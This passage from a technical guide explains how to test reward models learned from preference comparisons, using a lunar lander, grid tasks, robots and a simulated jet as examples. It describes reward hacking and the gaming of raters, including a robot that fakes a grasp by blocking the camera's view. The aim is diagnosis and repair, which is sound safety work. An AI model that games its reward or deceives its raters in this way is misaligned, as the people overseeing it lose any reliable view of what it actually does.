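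Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) later tested other remedies in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, and built six grid tasks with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a perfect sign of success, but the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else. A lander's stillness is misleading in the same way, because a crashed lander is also still.

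Chen and colleagues' method picks the most informative trajectories and has the rater place each one in a complete ranking. In a task with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The usual method's returns varied widely over its five runs because some runs learned the goal and others learned the clue. A team that trains only one reward model might therefore get one that learned the goal and miss the problem. Chen and colleagues describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

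People can also explain their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. Swapping the colours reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 98% to 54%. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model was mostly choosing by colour.

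Their method attaches a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". It splits the reward into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, then trains the first part to account for the preference. This raised accuracy after the swap from 54% to 82%, or to 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. The reasons were synthetic, and real ones would be less consistent. Still, a rater who has just compared two landings could easily add a reason such as "both legs stayed down".

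A remedy that takes fewer resources is to collect pairs that differ in only one respect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this for language models and adds pairs marked as ties, which train the reward model to ignore irrelevant features. For a lander, a landing from the left and its mirror image would make a suitable tie.

### Probe trajectories

A probe trajectory is a flight designed to test one particular mistake. A team can make one by flying the simulator by hand or altering the end of a recorded landing. All the probes should have the same length and start in the same state, so that neither a constant in the reward nor shaping at the start affects their ranking.

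Suppose a reward model has learned to give 1 point for every step at which the craft is low and almost still. Here are its scores for five invented flights of 500 steps:

| Probe | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft landing | Rests on the pad from step 250 | 250 |
| Fast touchdown | Crashes at step 100, after which the wreck lies still | 400 |
| Hover | Stays just above the pad from step 200 | 300 |
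| Landing beside the pad | Rests on the ground from step 250 | 250 |
| Tipping over after contact | Touches down at step 250 and lies still from step 280 | 220 |

The soft landing should rank first by a clear margin, but it ties for third and the crash ranks first. This model would have got every held-out comparison right if the comparisons had only paired landings with flights still high in the air.

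Landing beside the pad is a particularly useful test because the lander flies well but comes down in the wrong place. *CriticHack* (2026) studies the equivalent mistake in robots, where the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. It recommends testing how a reward model scores such failures relative to other attempts by the policy it will be used to train, and adding similar examples to the training data.

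Some probes don't need a human judgement. Over level ground with no wind, a flight and its mirror image should get the same score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applied the same idea to language models and found that rewording two answers without changing their meaning could reverse which one scored higher.

Probes only catch mistakes that someone thought of. Someone designing probes for the reaching arm probably wouldn't have included a fast spin. The team should therefore add the agent's strangest flights to the probe set after each training run.

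### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, as in a benchmark, a program can compare it with the learned one directly. But two different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

EPIC begins by removing any potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to s′ with action a, it computes

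$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has subtracted Φ(s) from the reward, it has also subtracted Φ(s) from R(s, A, S′), and the minus sign in front of that term adds it back. The other terms cancel the rest of the shaping and any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of test transitions and turns it into a distance:

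$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Agents trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2. Another reward, Mirage, matched the true reward everywhere except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal.

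| Reward | Distance, random test data | Distance, expert test data | Distance, mixed test data | True return of new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial imitation | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage seemed almost identical to the true reward on expert data, because the expert never went near the distant spot. Only the mixture of expert and random behaviour revealed the difference. A lander's test data should likewise mix landings, crashes, hovers and half-random flights. If the data contain no landings, the distance gives almost no information about how the model rewards landings.

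Tien and colleagues found that the choice of test data can reverse which of two learned rewards appears more accurate. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the data used to fit them (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that agents visited during training (0.707 against 0.598). The most useful test data therefore come from a trained agent, which removes much of the benefit of testing a reward without training an agent on it.

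EPIC has two other limits for landing. Because it ignores constants, it can't detect the one that causes hovering when episode lengths vary. Its guarantee is also loose. The theorem limits the return lost by following the learned reward to

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the test data miss places that the best policies visit. With K = 1, a typical reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 160 points. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy could lose more than 200 anyway. A small distance is encouraging, but it doesn't certify that a craft will land.

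Without a true reward, a team can still measure the distances between several learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that rewards in a large cluster are more likely to be right, since different methods produced similar results. But if all the methods used the same flawed comparisons, they could easily make the same mistake.

### Training a fresh agent

The most direct test is to freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch, and see whether that agent succeeds at the task. The performance of the agent trained alongside the reward is a poor substitute for this test. In the maze, that agent had a return of −5.4 with adversarial imitation, almost as good as with the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3.

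A new agent can also fail when the reward is right, because reinforcement learning is unreliable. To tell these cases apart, the team can score the agent's flights and some demonstrated landings under the learned reward. The reward is wrong if the agent's bad flights score higher, but if the landings score higher, the agent hasn't found them yet. Tien and colleagues saw this second pattern in Half Cheetah with their largest dataset, where the poor agents scored 191 under the learned reward and the good ones scored 816.

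An agent can also land successfully even if its reward model wrongly ranks crashing above hovering, so a landing test won't reveal the error. If something later blocks the pad, the agent will crash when it should wait. The team can look for such mistakes by testing in altered conditions, such as strong wind or a blocked pad.

### Why the average return misleads

Here are three invented agents with the standard Lunar Lander reward:

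| Agent | Flights that land | Return when it lands | Return otherwise | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but careless | 60% | 270 | −120 (crash) | 114 |
| Slow and careful | 90% | 140 | −120 (crash) | 114 |
| Hovers above the pad | 0% | – | 114 (time runs out) | 114 |

The careful agent uses far more fuel, and the hovering one gains about 165 points for its approach and loses 51 for fuel. A table of average returns would show no difference between them. The median wouldn't help much, since it would be highest for the careless agent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares whole reward distributions for language models because averages miss differences among the highest-scoring outputs.

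A team should report the landing rate, with the returns of landings and failures listed separately. The rate also needs a confidence interval. If k of n flights land and p̂ = k/n, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler textbook formula, it gives a sensible answer when every flight lands:

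| Landings | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

Nehma and colleagues counted 92 landings in 100 attempts on their simulated Moon. The 95% confidence interval for the landing rate is 85% to 96%, which excludes their stated rate of 98%. Concluding with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1% would take about 300 flights without a crash.

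These intervals account for random variation between flights but not between training runs. Suppose a team trains five agents and flies each one 100 times. Three always land and two never do. Pooling the flights gives 300 landings in 500 and an interval of 56% to 64%, but no agent has a landing rate near that range. The team wants to know how often training produces an agent that lands. Three of the five agents did, which gives an interval of 23% to 88%.

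### An aircraft that learned its approach

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) used several of these measures on a simulated jet with three tasks: flying in formation with another aircraft (Follow), pursuing one that turns at random (Chase), and approaching a runway (Land). A synthetic rater made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, and they fitted either neural networks or trees of yes-or-no tests to the answers.

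They measured success by a regret ratio:

$$\frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

Each G is the median true return of agents that use the true reward, the learned reward or random actions. If these are −40, −48 and −200, the ratio is 8/160, or 0.05. A ratio of 0 means that the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a negative ratio means that it worked better. Here are the medians over ten runs:

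| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Tree that minimises wrong predictions | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Tree that minimises variance | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.062 |

On Follow and Land, the trees that minimised wrong predictions matched the rater's answers more often than the networks did, yet they produced worse policies. One possible reason is that a tree gives the same reward everywhere within a region, so the agent gains nothing by improving until it reaches a region with a higher reward. However, the researchers counted errors on the same comparisons used to fit the models, and these trees were built to minimise that count. On separate test flights, the networks ranked flights as well as the trees or slightly better.

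The ratio of 0.014 for Land is limited evidence that a reward for successful landings can be learned, because the synthetic rater's reward for this task includes no bonus for landing. Instead, it penalizes the aircraft at every step for height, sideways offset, tilt, heading error, g-force, thrust and several other things. An episode ends when the aircraft passes the ideal landing position or after 25 steps, and the aircraft never has to touch down and stay down. The closest equivalent to a crash penalty is a deduction of 10 points for each step spent too close to the ground before the runway.

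The reward for Land is graded, so almost any two approaches differ in total reward, and each comparison gives some information about how to fly better. This probably explains much of the good result. Land had the most complicated reward of the three tasks, so the networks didn't need a simple one. But the study didn't include a version in which the rater only judged whether the aircraft had landed, so it can't show how much harder that would have been. The researchers also used their knowledge that episodes usually ended in success when they forced the learned reward to be negative so that the agent wouldn't prolong the episode.

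The robustness results need the same caution. Performance held up until about 20% of the rater's answers were wrong, but the simulated errors fell mostly on pairs with similar returns, not on touchdowns that look alike but end differently.

### Watching the flights

Numbers can't show everything an agent does, so people also have to watch it. They should watch some flights chosen at random and some with the highest learned return. It helps if at least one viewer took no part in the labelling.

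Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights from the best run of each model. The plots for Chase showed that the agent with the better tree dropped below the safe altitude in 8 of the 500, a rare failure that an average return would not reveal. Inspecting flights can also miss differences in performance. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023), a later account of the study, notes that the best tree and the best network produced almost indistinguishable flights on Follow, although their measured performance differed.

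Viewers can also fall for the same trick as the original raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand in front of the object, in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp although the hand held nothing. Raters who saw the scene from that angle rewarded the trick. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. In a three-dimensional landing task, a craft that comes down behind the pad could similarly appear to have landed on it when viewed through a single camera.

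Inspecting the learned reward can explain the behaviour seen in the flights. A saliency map records how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. On the feeding task, the map showed that the reward kept rising as the spoon moved in one direction, even past the mouth, where it should have started to fall. For a lander, the effect of moving right should change sign at the centre of the pad. A reward tree is even easier to check. In one tree for Chase, Bewley and colleagues found a region whose reward came from a single step of a single flight.

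### From symptom to remedy

Before changing the reward, the team should check that demonstrated landings don't already outscore the agent's failures. If they do, the agent needs more training or an easier starting point. Otherwise, the way the agent fails usually suggests where to look:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashing | The model rewards low altitude at any speed | The fast-touchdown probe scores above the soft landing | Compare fast touchdowns with soft ones, and keep labelling as the agent trains |
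| Hovering | A positive constant favours long episodes, or raters penalised crashes before they had seen a landing | Subtracting a constant stops the hover from outscoring the landing, or the hover wins even at equal length | Use a fixed horizon, and compare demonstrated landings with long hovers |
| Quitting early, by crashing or leaving the screen | Every step costs reward, and the end of the episode stops the losses | A quick exit outscores a landing only when the episode lengths differ | Use a fixed horizon, or learn separate rewards for the landed and crashed end states |
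| Missing the pad | Nearly all the judged landings were on the pad, so position never affected the answers | The landing beside the pad scores as high as the one on it | Add pairs that differ only in position, and move the pad between flights |
| Failing to stay upright | Clips stop at first contact, or the model's inputs leave out tilt or leg contact | The tipping probe scores as high as the soft landing | Extend clips past touchdown, and add an "at rest and upright" input |
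| Deceiving the rater | The camera hides depth, speed or contact | A second camera or a contact sensor contradicts the rater's answers | Add depth cues and a second view, then relabel the affected flights |
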